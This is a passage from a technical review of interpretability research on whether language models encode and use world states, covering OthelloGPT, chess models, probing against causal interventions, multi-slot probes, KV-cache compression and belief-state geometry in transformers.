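Lists 1 and 2 get the same label in three of the four cases, so R-IB is 0.75. List 3 matches list 1 twice and list 2 three times, which makes five matches out of eight, so D-IB is 1 − 5/8 = 0.375. A model that learned every board's label would have an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of only about 0.5, because two boards with random labels share a label half the time. The paper therefore rescales the measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

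### Othello and a walk along a line

Vafa and colleagues tested transformers and four kinds of network that compress their input into a running summary (RNNs, LSTMs, Mamba and Mamba-2). The Othello inputs were 210 ten-move openings, all reorderings of the same moves, so a network couldn't score well based only on which tiles had been played. The researchers also used a simpler problem, the lattice, in which a walker on a line of five positions steps left, steps right or stays put. The only illegal moves are steps off either end.

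In the table, the first number in each cell is for a network with random parameters and the second is for one trained to predict the next move.

| Network | Lattice, R-IB | Lattice, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.27, 0.48 | 0.74, 0.68 | 0.71, 0.70 | 0.84, 0.62 |
| RNN | 0.35, 0.57 | 0.75, 0.80 | 0.23, 0.63 | 0.99, 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46, 0.78 | 0.72, 0.92 | 0.44, 0.56 | 0.68, 0.61 |
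| Mamba | 0.26, 0.57 | 0.77, 0.87 | 0.30, 0.68 | 0.93, 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24, 0.62 | 0.79, 0.86 | 0.47, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.69 |

On the lattice, training helped all the networks respect state, but the trained transformer had the lowest score on both measures. In Othello, training made every network worse at distinguishing boards and didn't make the transformer better at respecting them. Yet every trained network's top predictions were legal at least 99% of the time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that networks can predict moves very well without relying on the board when they learn something new.

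The untrained baselines make this harder to interpret. A transformer that has never seen a game of Othello scores at least as well as a trained one on both measures, so a good score can't require much knowledge of the board. Yet the trained transformer was much better at learning facts about the board. When the researchers fine-tuned both to identify whether black or white had more discs, the trained one was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%.

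The paper reports that networks with better scores on the two measures also did better on three such tasks, with correlations of up to 0.96, but it omits the signs of these correlations. When recalculated from the paper's tables across all ten trained and untrained networks, the correlations are almost exactly the same size but negative, meaning that networks with better scores did worse on the new tasks. Much of the negative correlation comes from the untrained RNN, which has an extreme D-IB and learned the tasks badly. Even so, the figures don't support the claim that the measures predict success.

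### Grouping boards by their legal moves

If the networks don't generalize by board, they might generalize by legal moves. A next-token partition groups all states that allow the same set of legal next tokens. Boards 1 and 2 above belong to one group. In the lattice, the three middle positions form a group because every step is legal there, and each end forms a group of its own. The partition is usually coarser than a dynamics-preserving abstraction, since it can merge states that have different legal moves later.

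Vafa and colleagues split D-IB into one score for different boards with the same legal moves and another for different boards with different legal moves. The trained transformer scored 0.46 on the first and 0.63 on the second. The other four networks also separated boards less well when the legal moves were the same. The lattice showed the same pattern, with transformer scores of 0.63 and 0.71.

This supports only a fairly weak pull towards the partition. A network that grouped boards only by their legal moves would score near 0 on the first measure and near 1 on the second. The transformer's overall D-IB in Othello, 0.624, is also almost the same as its score for boards with different legal moves, 0.625. Pairs of boards with the same legal moves must therefore be a tiny share of the total, and merging them can't explain most of the transformer's failures to tell boards apart. Boards with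 the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common, so a network that represented every disc and generalized from each board to similar ones might show the same gap.

The researchers also fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. The Mamba models in particular often got some discs wrong, but the legal moves on the reconstructed board frequently matched those on the true one. In one example, several tiles were wrong but the legal moves were exactly right. Vafa and colleagues infer that the network recovers "enough of" the board to work out what is legal. That inference is natural, but some errors would leave the legal moves unchanged by chance, as a wrong colour at d would in the single-row game. The inference would be stronger if the same number of errors placed at random changed the legal moves much more often.

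### Planets and forces

In the paper's best-known result, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated orbits until it predicted positions almost perfectly, then fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity on each planet. A search for the formula that best fitted its predictions gave a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems, while a simple method given the true state recovered Newton's law every time. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to the input format, which split each coordinate into 7,000 unrelated tokens and left the model with a poor map of space. They gave small transformers continuous coordinates instead. A model given only the last two positions encoded the forces almost perfectly, whereas one given 100 encoded the shape of the ellipse and predicted distant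 positions more accurately. A model's representations can therefore depend on which method of prediction its inputs make easiest, even when the data describe the same world.

### What a model encodes while it plays

The results from fine-tuning and from probes may conflict less than they seem. The fine-tuning labels are random, so even someone who could see the board perfectly would have no basis for guessing a new board's label. A network's guesses depend on the fine-tuning as well as on what it encoded beforehand. When the same trained transformer was fine-tuned on 500 examples instead of 100, its D-IB rose from 0.62 to 0.85 and its R-IB fell from 0.70 to 0.58. A model could encode every disc while it plays and still generalize from some other feature when fine-tuned on random labels.

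The edits by Nanda and colleagues are better evidence about what happens during play, and they partly answer the objection about legal moves. The same vector changes a given tile from "yours" to "mine" in every game, but how this changes the legal moves depends on the discs around it. If the vector stood only for a fixed change in the legal moves, it would be wrong in most positions. The low error rate across 1,000 positions suggests that the model combines the edited tile with information about the other tiles. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) repeated the edits on newly trained models, and the predictions again shifted as expected.

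*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the usual account as a two-step procedure in which the model updates the board and then derives the legal moves from it. But the model may not always find the moves this way. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the model has simpler methods for late positions, where few tiles are empty and most of those are legal. Edits still worked in these positions, with 0.11 errors on average, so the model seems to use the board alongside any shortcuts.

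The model may work out the board using many narrow rules. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes work by student researchers who found individual neurons that each update a few tiles after a particular move. Some of these rules are wrong in some positions, but together they nearly always give the right board. Mitchell doubts that such a collection would adapt to a different board, such as a 10×10 one. This work concerns how the model works out the state of the board and leaves open how much of that state it represents.

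### Chess and deliberately difficult games

Researchers have used chess to test whether models that usually play legally have learned the rules behind the moves. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the moves of real games and asked it to write out the resulting board. They then played random sequences of four legal moves from the board it wrote and counted how many were also legal from the true one. The proportion fell from about 0.6 for games of five moves to about 0.015 for games of 50. But the probability of a legal next move stayed close to one.

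Testing several moves ahead thus reveals errors that testing only the next move can miss. Boards with the same legal moves now can allow different moves later, so a longer test is more likely to distinguish them. The GPT-4o test measures what the model could write down when asked for the board, so it doesn't show what the model encodes when it only continues a game. GPT-4o is also well behind the frontier models of late 2026.

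In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 small transformers on chess games and tested them against an opponent that always chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. In ordinary tests, the models trained on the largest collections of games predicted legal moves more than 99.7% of the time. Against this opponent, one trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of games.

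The models trained on games between people failed less often at first. One of them, trained on 16 million of these games, failed in just under 40% of games when play began from familiar openings, but in 86% when play began after 60 random moves. It seems to have learned the rules less well than its ordinary accuracy suggests, and to depend on positions like those people reach.

Balogh and Jelasity could decode boards from these models too, but found little sign that the boards affected the moves. In a separate attack aimed at the decoded board, most of the best-trained models' illegal moves were also illegal on that board, so the models played them even though the information needed to reject them was present. The probes read only the last layer, so an earlier layer might still have used the board. Balogh and Jelasity also didn't make the kind of edits that worked in OthelloGPT.

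Networks can also be trained to output the whole state. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained networks to give the complete position after every move, including details such as castling rights, and counted an answer as correct only if everything was right. They tested the networks on games between people and on random games. At the two smallest sizes, recurrent networks did much better than transformers. At larger sizes, nearly all the networks did well on human games, but their results still differed on random games of the same length. Such tests can show what an architecture is able to track, but not what it would track if it only had to predict moves, because the networks were trained to output every part of the state.

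### Same legal moves, different boards

Chawla and colleagues ran the closest existing experiment to a direct test, training single models on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant of Othello, only the outermost trapped discs change colour, so the same list of moves can be legal in both games but lead to different boards. The model encoded both boards while both games remained plausible, though its encoding of the tiles that differed became less accurate as play went on. In another variant, trapped discs disappear, and long lists that are legal in both games almost never come from that variant. On such lists, probes recovered the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy but the variant's board with only 67%. The models seem to encode a second board less accurately when it doesn't help them predict moves. However, the two boards usually allow different moves, so this doesn't show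 whether a model encodes differences that have no effect on the next move.

To test that, researchers could collect pairs of ordinary Othello games that fill the same tiles and allow the same legal moves, but differ in the colours of some discs. They would train probes on other games and test them only on the discs that differ. If the model keeps just the legal moves, the probes should do no better than probes on an untrained network, which would pick up any information about the colours contained in the order of the moves. If the model keeps the whole board, perhaps because the difference will matter a turn later, the probes should be nearly as accurate on these discs as on any other tile.

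An edit could then test whether the model uses the difference. The researchers would erase the black disc at e on the two single-row boards. Black could then play at e on board 2, trapping the white disc at d, but not on board 1. A model that encodes the colour at d should predict the new move only on board 2, whereas one that encodes only the legal moves should respond to the edit the same way on both boards.

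## Whether information found inside a model is information it uses

Suppose a probe recovers the colour of an Othello disc from a model's activations, but changing that colour inside the model never changes its moves. Some researchers would say the model represents the disc because the information is present. Others would say it doesn't, because the model can't act on the information.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation deployable in a context if it plays a causal role in how the model responds to that context. Otherwise the representation is inert, even if a probe can read it. It is flexibly deployable if the model can also use it in contexts other than the one that produced it.

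The right standard depends on the purpose. Someone who monitors a model by reading its activations only needs the facts to be decodable, but a user who relies on the model's answers doesn't benefit from a fact the model encodes without using.

### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe learns from examples, so it may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) measures this by giving each word a random label, which a probe can predict only by memorizing. One probe trained to label words as nouns, verbs and so on scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones. A linear probe did about as well on the real labels (97.2%) but scored only 71.2% on the random ones, so its success is better evidence about the model.

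A probe may also rely on something that only accompanies the property being tested. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical categories that detects the specific word instead. Even a property that a model does encode may be irrelevant to its task. In the synthetic tests of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered properties that the task didn't need with high accuracy.

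In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested whether tiny transformers use the information that probes can decode from them. The models complete strings such as "([{}])", in which each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Probes could partly decode how many brackets were open, but removing the directions they relied on didn't lower the models' accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection. Further interventions suggested that the decodable information does help attention find the right bracket, so a removal that doesn't lower accuracy is not conclusive evidence that the removed information is unused.

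Larger language models can also give a wrong answer even when a probe can recover the right one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model named the wrong candidate, a probe on its last layer recovered the correct one 73.9% of the time. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a probe on a 14-billion-parameter model was always right in a test of syntax, while the model itself was right 79.2% of the time.

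### What a failed probe leaves open

Earlier papers quoted in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) treated a probe's low accuracy as a sign that the model doesn't represent the property. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), the current consensus is that a failed linear probe shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at the point in the model where the probe was applied.

A probe may miss information because it reads the wrong position. Li, Cao and Cheung recovered only 8% of the containers' contents at the last position, but over 95% where the text mentions the objects. A probe may also test for the information in the wrong form. Linear probes on OthelloGPT did poorly at telling black from white, but almost perfectly at telling "mine" from "yours".

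Activations can affect a model's answer even when probes find little in them. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer trained to count shapes. This kind of model processes an image as a grid of patches. They copied the middle-layer activations of a square from an image with two shapes into an image that contained only that square. The model's answer changed from one to two, although probes found no precise count in the square's patches. In the last layers, probes recovered the count from the same kind of patch over 90% of the time, but copying the activations no longer had any effect.

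Probe accuracy can mislead researchers about where a model uses information. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) reports that the attention heads that best encode a text's time horizon are almost entirely different from the heads that use it.

### Two characters at one position

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) looked for facts that a model carries forward from one part of a text to the next. They wrote 10,000 prompts in which a user describes eight characters for a story and asks for an opinion. Four sentences about each character imply one of 15 traits, such as calm or ambitious, without naming it. They recorded activations at the full stops of these sentences in a middle layer of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model.

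At every full stop, their multi-slot probe had to predict the trait of every character described so far. It contains $K$ linear classifiers, called slots, and a router for each character that decides how much weight each slot gets. For character $e$ and activation $h_t$, the weights and the predicted probabilities of the traits are

$$\alpha_{e,t}=\operatorname{softmax}(R_e^{\top}h_t),\qquad p_{e,t}=\operatorname{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{e,t,k}\,W_k^{\top}h_t\Big),$$

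where $R_e$ is the router, $W_k$ is the classifier in slot $k$, and softmax turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1. The probe learns by itself what to use each slot for.

With one slot, the probe is an ordinary linear probe, and it was right 29.7% of the time. Two slots raised this to 47.0% and four to 56.3%, compared with 6.7% for guessing. One slot specialized in the character the text was describing and another in the character just before. These two slots read almost unrelated directions, so a search for one fixed "calm" direction would have missed much of the information about the previous character. Accuracy was nearly perfect for the current character, high for the previous one, and lower for characters further back, except for the first in the list.

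The model thus carries one character's trait into the description of the next before anyone asks about either. To find out whether it uses this copy, Bogdan and Lindsey switched to short lists that name one trait per character. In their example, Alice is tall, Bob is cool, and Carol and David come after them, in that order. They asked the model who came after Alice. The answer is Bob, but in a second list, with Alice and Carol swapped, it is David. They ran the model on the second list and copied only the activations at Bob's and David's sentences into the original run. Those sentences are the same in both lists, but the copied activations carry a different record of who came before. The model shifted towards answering "David".

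They ran similar tests for three other questions. For the question about opposite traits, they added a direction to the activations instead of copying them.

| Question | Changing the information at Alice's own words | Changing the copy at Bob's words |
|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | large effect | clear effect |
| Do any neighbours have opposite traits? | no clear effect | clear effect |
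| Is anyone tall? | clear effect | almost none |
| What is the tall character's name? | clear effect | none |

The model can use the copy to compare neighbours, but doesn't use it to answer direct questions about one character. Whether a model uses a piece of information can therefore depend on the question, so a single intervention tested with a single question can't show that the information is useless.

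The last two rows also have a more ordinary explanation. Alice's own words were still in the text and contradicted the altered copy, so the model may have relied on the better source. Blocking attention to her words would show whether the model can use the copy without them.

### Food and drinks

Bogdan and Lindsey also tried sentences that encourage a model to store two pairings at one position: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model then had to complete a phrase such as "Bob is the one who prepares", where the right answer is "drinks". Because "food" comes after both names, the causal mask prevents the model from linking it to either person at an earlier position. They tested 100 variations with four phrases each.

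Qwen3-32B barely did better than chance. Larger models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, also made frequent mistakes. A model could reach 75% by storing one pairing for each object and guessing the other, so moderately high scores don't show that it stored both. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the newest frontier models in the test, succeeded most consistently.

Most models were nearly perfect when each pairing had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", which lets them attach the food to each name in turn. These controls support the idea that the difficulty comes from storing two pairings at one position. But the original wording is rarer in ordinary English than either control, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the difference.

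Only the developers can examine the activations of the models that passed. Those models may store both pairings on "food", or one on "food" and the other on the full stop. The test also required an immediate answer, whereas a model that reasons in writing can remove the difficulty by restating the sentence as two simpler ones.

### A grid that models encode but rarely use

Lepori and colleagues tested whether models can use a layout they must infer from a text. The researchers assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid and gave the model the words in the order a random walk visited them. The text never mentioned the grid, but consecutive words were always neighbours on it. For other texts, the researchers arranged the words in a line and gave the model randomly chosen pairs of neighbours.

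One way the researchers measured whether the activations reflect the layout was normalized Dirichlet energy,

$$E=\frac{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2},$$

where $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. A low value means that neighbouring words have similar activations. In four open-weight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, the activations generally came to match the layout as the text grew longer.

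The models could continue a walk with a valid neighbour when the walk was in their own unfinished response. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to name the next word in a reply, although their activations matched the layout about equally well in both cases.

In a harder task, the model was given the walk and then examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two rows below it, and had to apply the rule to a new word. On a 4×4 grid, models were right about 40% of the time for rules of one or two steps. They mostly did worse on the larger grid. They scored higher on lines for the one-step rule, but those scores are hard to interpret because picking a neighbour at random would be right about half the time.

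Lepori and colleagues regard 40% accuracy as better than trivial, but it is only slightly better than guessing. For the one-step rule, picking a random neighbour would be right a third of the time. For the two-step rule, the six examples use 12 of the 16 words and the question uses another, so picking one of the remaining three at random would also be right a third of the time.

In a control, the prompt stated the coordinates of every word. Accuracy rose substantially, and some models exceeded 75% on the 4×4 grid, so their main difficulty wasn't learning the rule. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the models largely don't use the layout in their activations.

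That conclusion rests mainly on the models' answers, since the researchers didn't edit the layout inside a model. Their measurements also suggest that the information may not have reached the positions where the model needed it, since the same words reflected the layout less well in the examples of the rule than in the walk. Or the models may have had no usable map at all. Neighbours on the grid appear next to each other in the text, so attention could make their activations similar just by mixing in information from nearby words.

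Four reasoning models from 2025 (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) did somewhat better. They received 1,500 steps or pairs and could reason in writing. Some had moderate success on lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models applied the rule almost perfectly when the prompt stated the layout. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often recognized a grid, though the grading didn't require them to place any word correctly. Limiting written reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Pro worse, but removing it sometimes made Gemini 2.5 Flash much better. These models are well behind the frontier models of late 2026, so their scores shouldn't be used to judge current models.

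### Putting the question first

A model that receives the question before the text can select what matters as it reads. The evidence is mixed on whether this improves its answers. Ye and colleagues trained separate models on arithmetic problems with the question first and with the question last, then tested them on problems longer than any in training. The table gives the accuracy of their standard 12-layer model.

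| Longest problems in training | Test problems | Question last | Question first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 operations | 23 operations | 77.9% | 77.9% |
| 21 operations | 32 operations | 84.3% | 84.5% |

Whether the question came first or last made almost no difference to the answers, but it did affect what probes could decode. On problems with 23 operations, a probe for whether the answer requires a quantity was right 94.7% of the time with the question last and 99.2% with it first. The model with the question first had more accurate information about which quantities were needed, but didn't solve more problems.

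Ordinary pretrained models do worse when the question comes first, as Ok and Lee found with multiple-choice questions. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) reports an 8.1-point gap for Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about images. Ok and Lee doubt that unfamiliarity with the format is the cause, because instruction tuning barely changed the gap and five worked examples improved accuracy by only about 3 points. But neither test is the same as training a model with the question first from the start, as Ye and colleagues did.

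The tasks also differ. Ye and colleagues' models wrote out their solutions, and step-by-step reasoning cut Ok and Lee's average gap by half. Much of the remaining gap may come from the answer options, since repeating the options alone after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points. These results don't show that an early question doesn't help a model decide what to track.

*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) examined how the question's position in the prompt affects the model's computation. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model received a list of objects and had to find, for example, the fruit. When the question came last, a small set of attention heads encoded the criterion "is a fruit" at the end of the prompt and attended to the matching object. When the researchers transferred this criterion to a prompt that asked for a vehicle, the model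 picked the fruit in 86% of cases. Disabling 79 heads, under 2% of the total, reduced accuracy from 100% to 22.5%.

With the question first, transferring the criterion had almost no effect. Sen Sharma and colleagues suspected that the model had already marked the matching object while reading the list. They tested this as follows:

1. They took two prompts with the same list, one asking for the fruit and one for the vehicle.
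2. They copied the activations at the last two positions from one prompt into the other.
3. They replaced the activations at each object with activations from prompts that asked other questions, so that only a third object, such as a hammer, should carry a mark saying that it matched.

If the model relies on the marks, it should choose the hammer, which fits neither question. It consistently chose the hammer when the copying in step 2 took place in an early or middle layer. When the question came last, the same procedure had little effect.

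This is stronger evidence of selectivity than Li, Cao and Cheung's experiment with coloured objects, which compared two models with different fine-tuning. Here one model stores different information about the same objects depending on the question. But the facts about the objects don't change during the list (an apple is always a fruit), so this experiment doesn't show whether an early question about Box 1 would make a model update only its information about Box 1.

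### Compressing a text before anyone asks about it

Methods for saving memory provide indirect evidence about where models keep facts. A transformer stores vectors called keys and values in a KV cache for every position it has processed, so that later positions can attend to them. Developers can shrink this cache by deleting the entries that seem least important. If a model had gathered the whole world state at a few positions, it should still be able to answer any question after developers keep those entries and delete most of the others.

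*How Query Visibility Changes KV-Cache Compression Rankings* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compares how compression methods performed when the question was visible and when it was hidden. The tests used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and texts of about 8,000 tokens. The table shows how three methods scored relative to the best of three very simple rules, on a scale where 1 is the full score.

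| Method | How it selects entries | Question hidden | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapKV | attention from the last 64 tokens | −0.066 | +0.132 |
| TOVA | attention from the last token | +0.095 | +0.198 |
| KeyDiff | how unusual the key is | +0.171 | +0.183 |

SnapKV did worse than the simple rules unless it could use the question. *KVzip* (2025) likewise reports that compressing a cache for one question makes answers to later questions about the same text less accurate.

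Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *The risk of KV cache compression*, prove a general limit. They measure the error of a compressed cache $\hat P$ relative to the full cache $P$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\nu}\,\lVert \mathrm{Att}(q\mid P)-\mathrm{Att}(q\mid\hat P)\rVert^2,$$

where $q$ is the vector that a later position uses to search the cache, $\nu$ is the distribution of such vectors, and $\mathrm{Att}$ is the result of attention. If attention can single out individual tokens, no method that lacks information about $\nu$ can guarantee a better error rate than random sampling across all cases. This is a worst-case result, so a method may still do well on particular texts.

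These findings fit the view that facts stay scattered through a text until a question arrives, but they don't establish it, because a method could delete the positions where the model had gathered the facts. KeyDiff also shows that much of the information can be kept without seeing the question. In one retrieval test with 90% of the cache deleted, it scored 0.663, compared with 0.993 for the full cache and 0.077 for SnapKV. However, that test's texts contain a lot of repetitive filler, which makes unusual entries easier to find, and KeyDiff's lead disappeared on more natural texts. Most importantly, the retrieval tests ask for facts that the text states outright, while a running record would matter most for facts that change.

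### A test that could settle the disagreement

A decisive test would need a change whose result the text never states. The operation that moves all the contents of one box into another without listing them would work well. Suppose that the clock starts in Box 2 and the text then moves everything from Box 2 into Box 5. The test could proceed as follows:

1. Give one model the same story with different questions, some about Box 5 and some about other boxes. Put the question last in half of the prompts and first in the other half.
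2. Probe every position and layer for the clock's new location, without adding any words that name it. Compare the results with probes on an untrained network and probes trained on random labels.
3. Wherever the new location is decodable, change it to Box 6 and see whether the answers change. Edit all the copies together, since the model might otherwise rely on one that the edit missed, and try several kinds of question.
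4. If the probes find nothing, block the question and everything after it from attending to the text before the transfer. A model that can still name the clock must have stored it at the transfer or later, in a form that the probes missed.

When the question comes after the story, suppose the clock's new location can be decoded while the model is still reading the story, and editing it at that point changes the answers. Then the model worked out a fact no one had asked about and can use it. If the location can be decoded only after the question, the model worked it out only when asked. When the question comes first, a model that keeps only what the goal requires should encode the clock's new location if the question is about Box 5, but not if it is about a box the transfer doesn't affect.

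Sen Sharma and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this design. It uses one model, identical lists and swapped questions, but nothing in the lists changes. Running the full test on a frontier model of late 2026 would need the developer's cooperation, because the edits require access to the model's activations.

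## Whether training rewards keeping facts that no one has asked about

No one has yet run such a test, but we can also approach the question by working out what training rewards. Training on next-token prediction scores a model only on its predictions, so keeping a fact about a situation helps only if it improves one of them, though not necessarily the next one. Suppose two stories are identical except that Anna hides a key in a drawer in one and in a vase in the other. If the next sentence is about the weather, the same words are likely in both stories. When Anna comes back for the key ten pages later, different words are likely in each. A good predictor therefore has to distinguish between situations that make the same next words likely but lead to different text later.

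### Beliefs about a hidden process

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and produce a token with every move. One example repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

Someone who starts reading in the middle doesn't know which part of the pattern comes next. Their belief state is the set of probabilities they should give to the possible hidden states after the digits they have read. If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, the belief after reading another token $x$ is

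$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that a process in state $i$ produces $x$ and moves to state $j$. Dividing by the bottom line, in which $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The table gives the beliefs for a few short texts.

| Digits so far | The fixed 0 is next | The fixed 1 is next | The random digit is next | Chance that the next digit is 1 |
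|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

After "0, 1" and after "1, 0", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is 0 in both cases, the digit after that must be 0 for "0, 1, 0", because the pattern starts again, and 1 for "1, 0, 0". A predictor that grouped texts only by their next-token probabilities would have merged "0, 1" with "1, 0", so it could not tell which digit comes next. Belief states merge texts only when everything that could follow has the same probabilities, much as a dynamics-preserving abstraction merges states.

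Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on two other processes and used linear regression to predict the correct belief state from the residual stream. In a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, the possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The regression recovered this fractal from the last layer. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the texts, the fractal disappeared, so the shape didn't come from the regression alone.

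The other process, RRXOR, is a better test of whether a model keeps facts with no immediate use. It produces two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if exactly one of those two is 1. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities, but the transformer still represented them differently. Distances between its representations closely matched the distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$).

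The regression recovered these beliefs only from all the layers combined. The last layer represented them poorly, as one would expect if it mainly serves the next prediction. This is another reason to doubt Tang and colleagues' search for a running record, which covered only the last layer.

These results don't show that a transformer must keep such distinctions. The proof that good prediction requires them applies to recurrent networks, and Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication for transformers, which can look back at the text, is "much less obvious". They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. They didn't test whether their own models use the beliefs to make predictions.

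The distinctions in RRXOR also constantly affect the text within a few tokens, whereas the location of a clock that no one mentions again never affects it.

### A hidden variable in ordinary-looking text

Processes with two or three tokens are much simpler than language, and no one can write down the hidden states behind English. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) therefore adds a hidden variable to text that a language model writes.

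Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model, wrote the text. At every token, Jerpelea pushed the model's activations in one of eight directions, each of which slightly changes the probabilities of the words. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate features. They were unrelated to each other, but Jerpelea arranged them in a ring. At each new token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours.

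Jerpelea then trained a transformer with 110 million parameters from scratch on 400,000 of these texts, each 256 tokens long. This student model received no information about the directions. A linear probe on its activations identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. An ideal observer who knew the ring and the writer's exact probabilities would have identified it 76.2% of the time.

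A second student learned from texts in which the active direction could switch to any of the other seven. A probe on this student was still right about 52% of the time on the ring texts. The first student's success therefore came mostly from identifying the active direction from the words, and only a little from having learned which switches were possible. The two students did equally well on the part of each text before the first switch, where having learned the ring can't help.

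The ring did leave a trace in the first student's activations. Jerpelea averaged them for each direction, again using only the text before the first switch, and looked for a plane in which the eight averages formed a circle. Of the 2,520 possible orders around a circle, the true one fitted best in the first student but not in the second.

This experiment studies belief states in a setting closer to natural language, but the hidden variable was immediately useful because it affected the next token. The result suggests that models infer hidden facts that help with the current prediction. It is weaker evidence that they infer facts that make no difference until later. Jerpelea also made no causal interventions to test whether the student used the information the probe found.

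### Work done for later tokens

The way training adjusts a model explains how it can reward work that helps only later. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which is high when the model gives the actual tokens low probabilities. The loss $\ell$ is a sum of terms $\ell_j$, one for the prediction made at each position $j$. Attention lets position $j$ collect what an earlier position $i$ computed, so a change in the computation at $i$ can reduce $\ell_j$. If $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters as the model uses them at position $i$, the gradient that training follows is

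$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j .$$

The terms with $j=i$ reward computations that help predict the next token, and those with $j>i$ reward computations that help with later ones.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why an earlier position might contain something useful to a later one. In pre-caching, the model computes a feature because it will help later, even if it is irrelevant to the current prediction. Breadcrumbs are features the model computes for the current prediction that also happen to help later.

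Wu and colleagues separated the two by training "myopic" models without the $j>i$ terms. These models can still use earlier positions, but training never rewards an earlier position for helping a later one. The myopia gap is the difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best ordinary one. If the gap is small, breadcrumbs are enough for good predictions.

They first built a task that makes pre-caching valuable. At every step, a two-layer transformer receives a random number $x_n$ and must output

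$$y_n=\begin{cases}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i}) & \text{with probability } p\\ x_n & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The input indicates which output is due. The easy way to produce the sum is to compute the sine of each number as it arrives, then add up ten stored sines when the sum is due. A model that waited would have to compute all ten sines in a single layer, which is much harder. Probes showed that the ordinary models computed the sines in advance. With $p=0.01$, their error (scaled by $p$) was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic models and 1.26 for always answering zero.

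When $p$ is 0.01, the chance that none of the next ten steps needs a given sine is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. Training therefore taught the model to compute values, about 90% of which it would never use. This is clear evidence that next-token training *can* reward preparing facts that no one asks about. But the task was designed to make it hard to leave the computation until the values were needed. It is much easier to wait for the query before working out what one box contains after a few operations, so the reward for doing it early is probably smaller.

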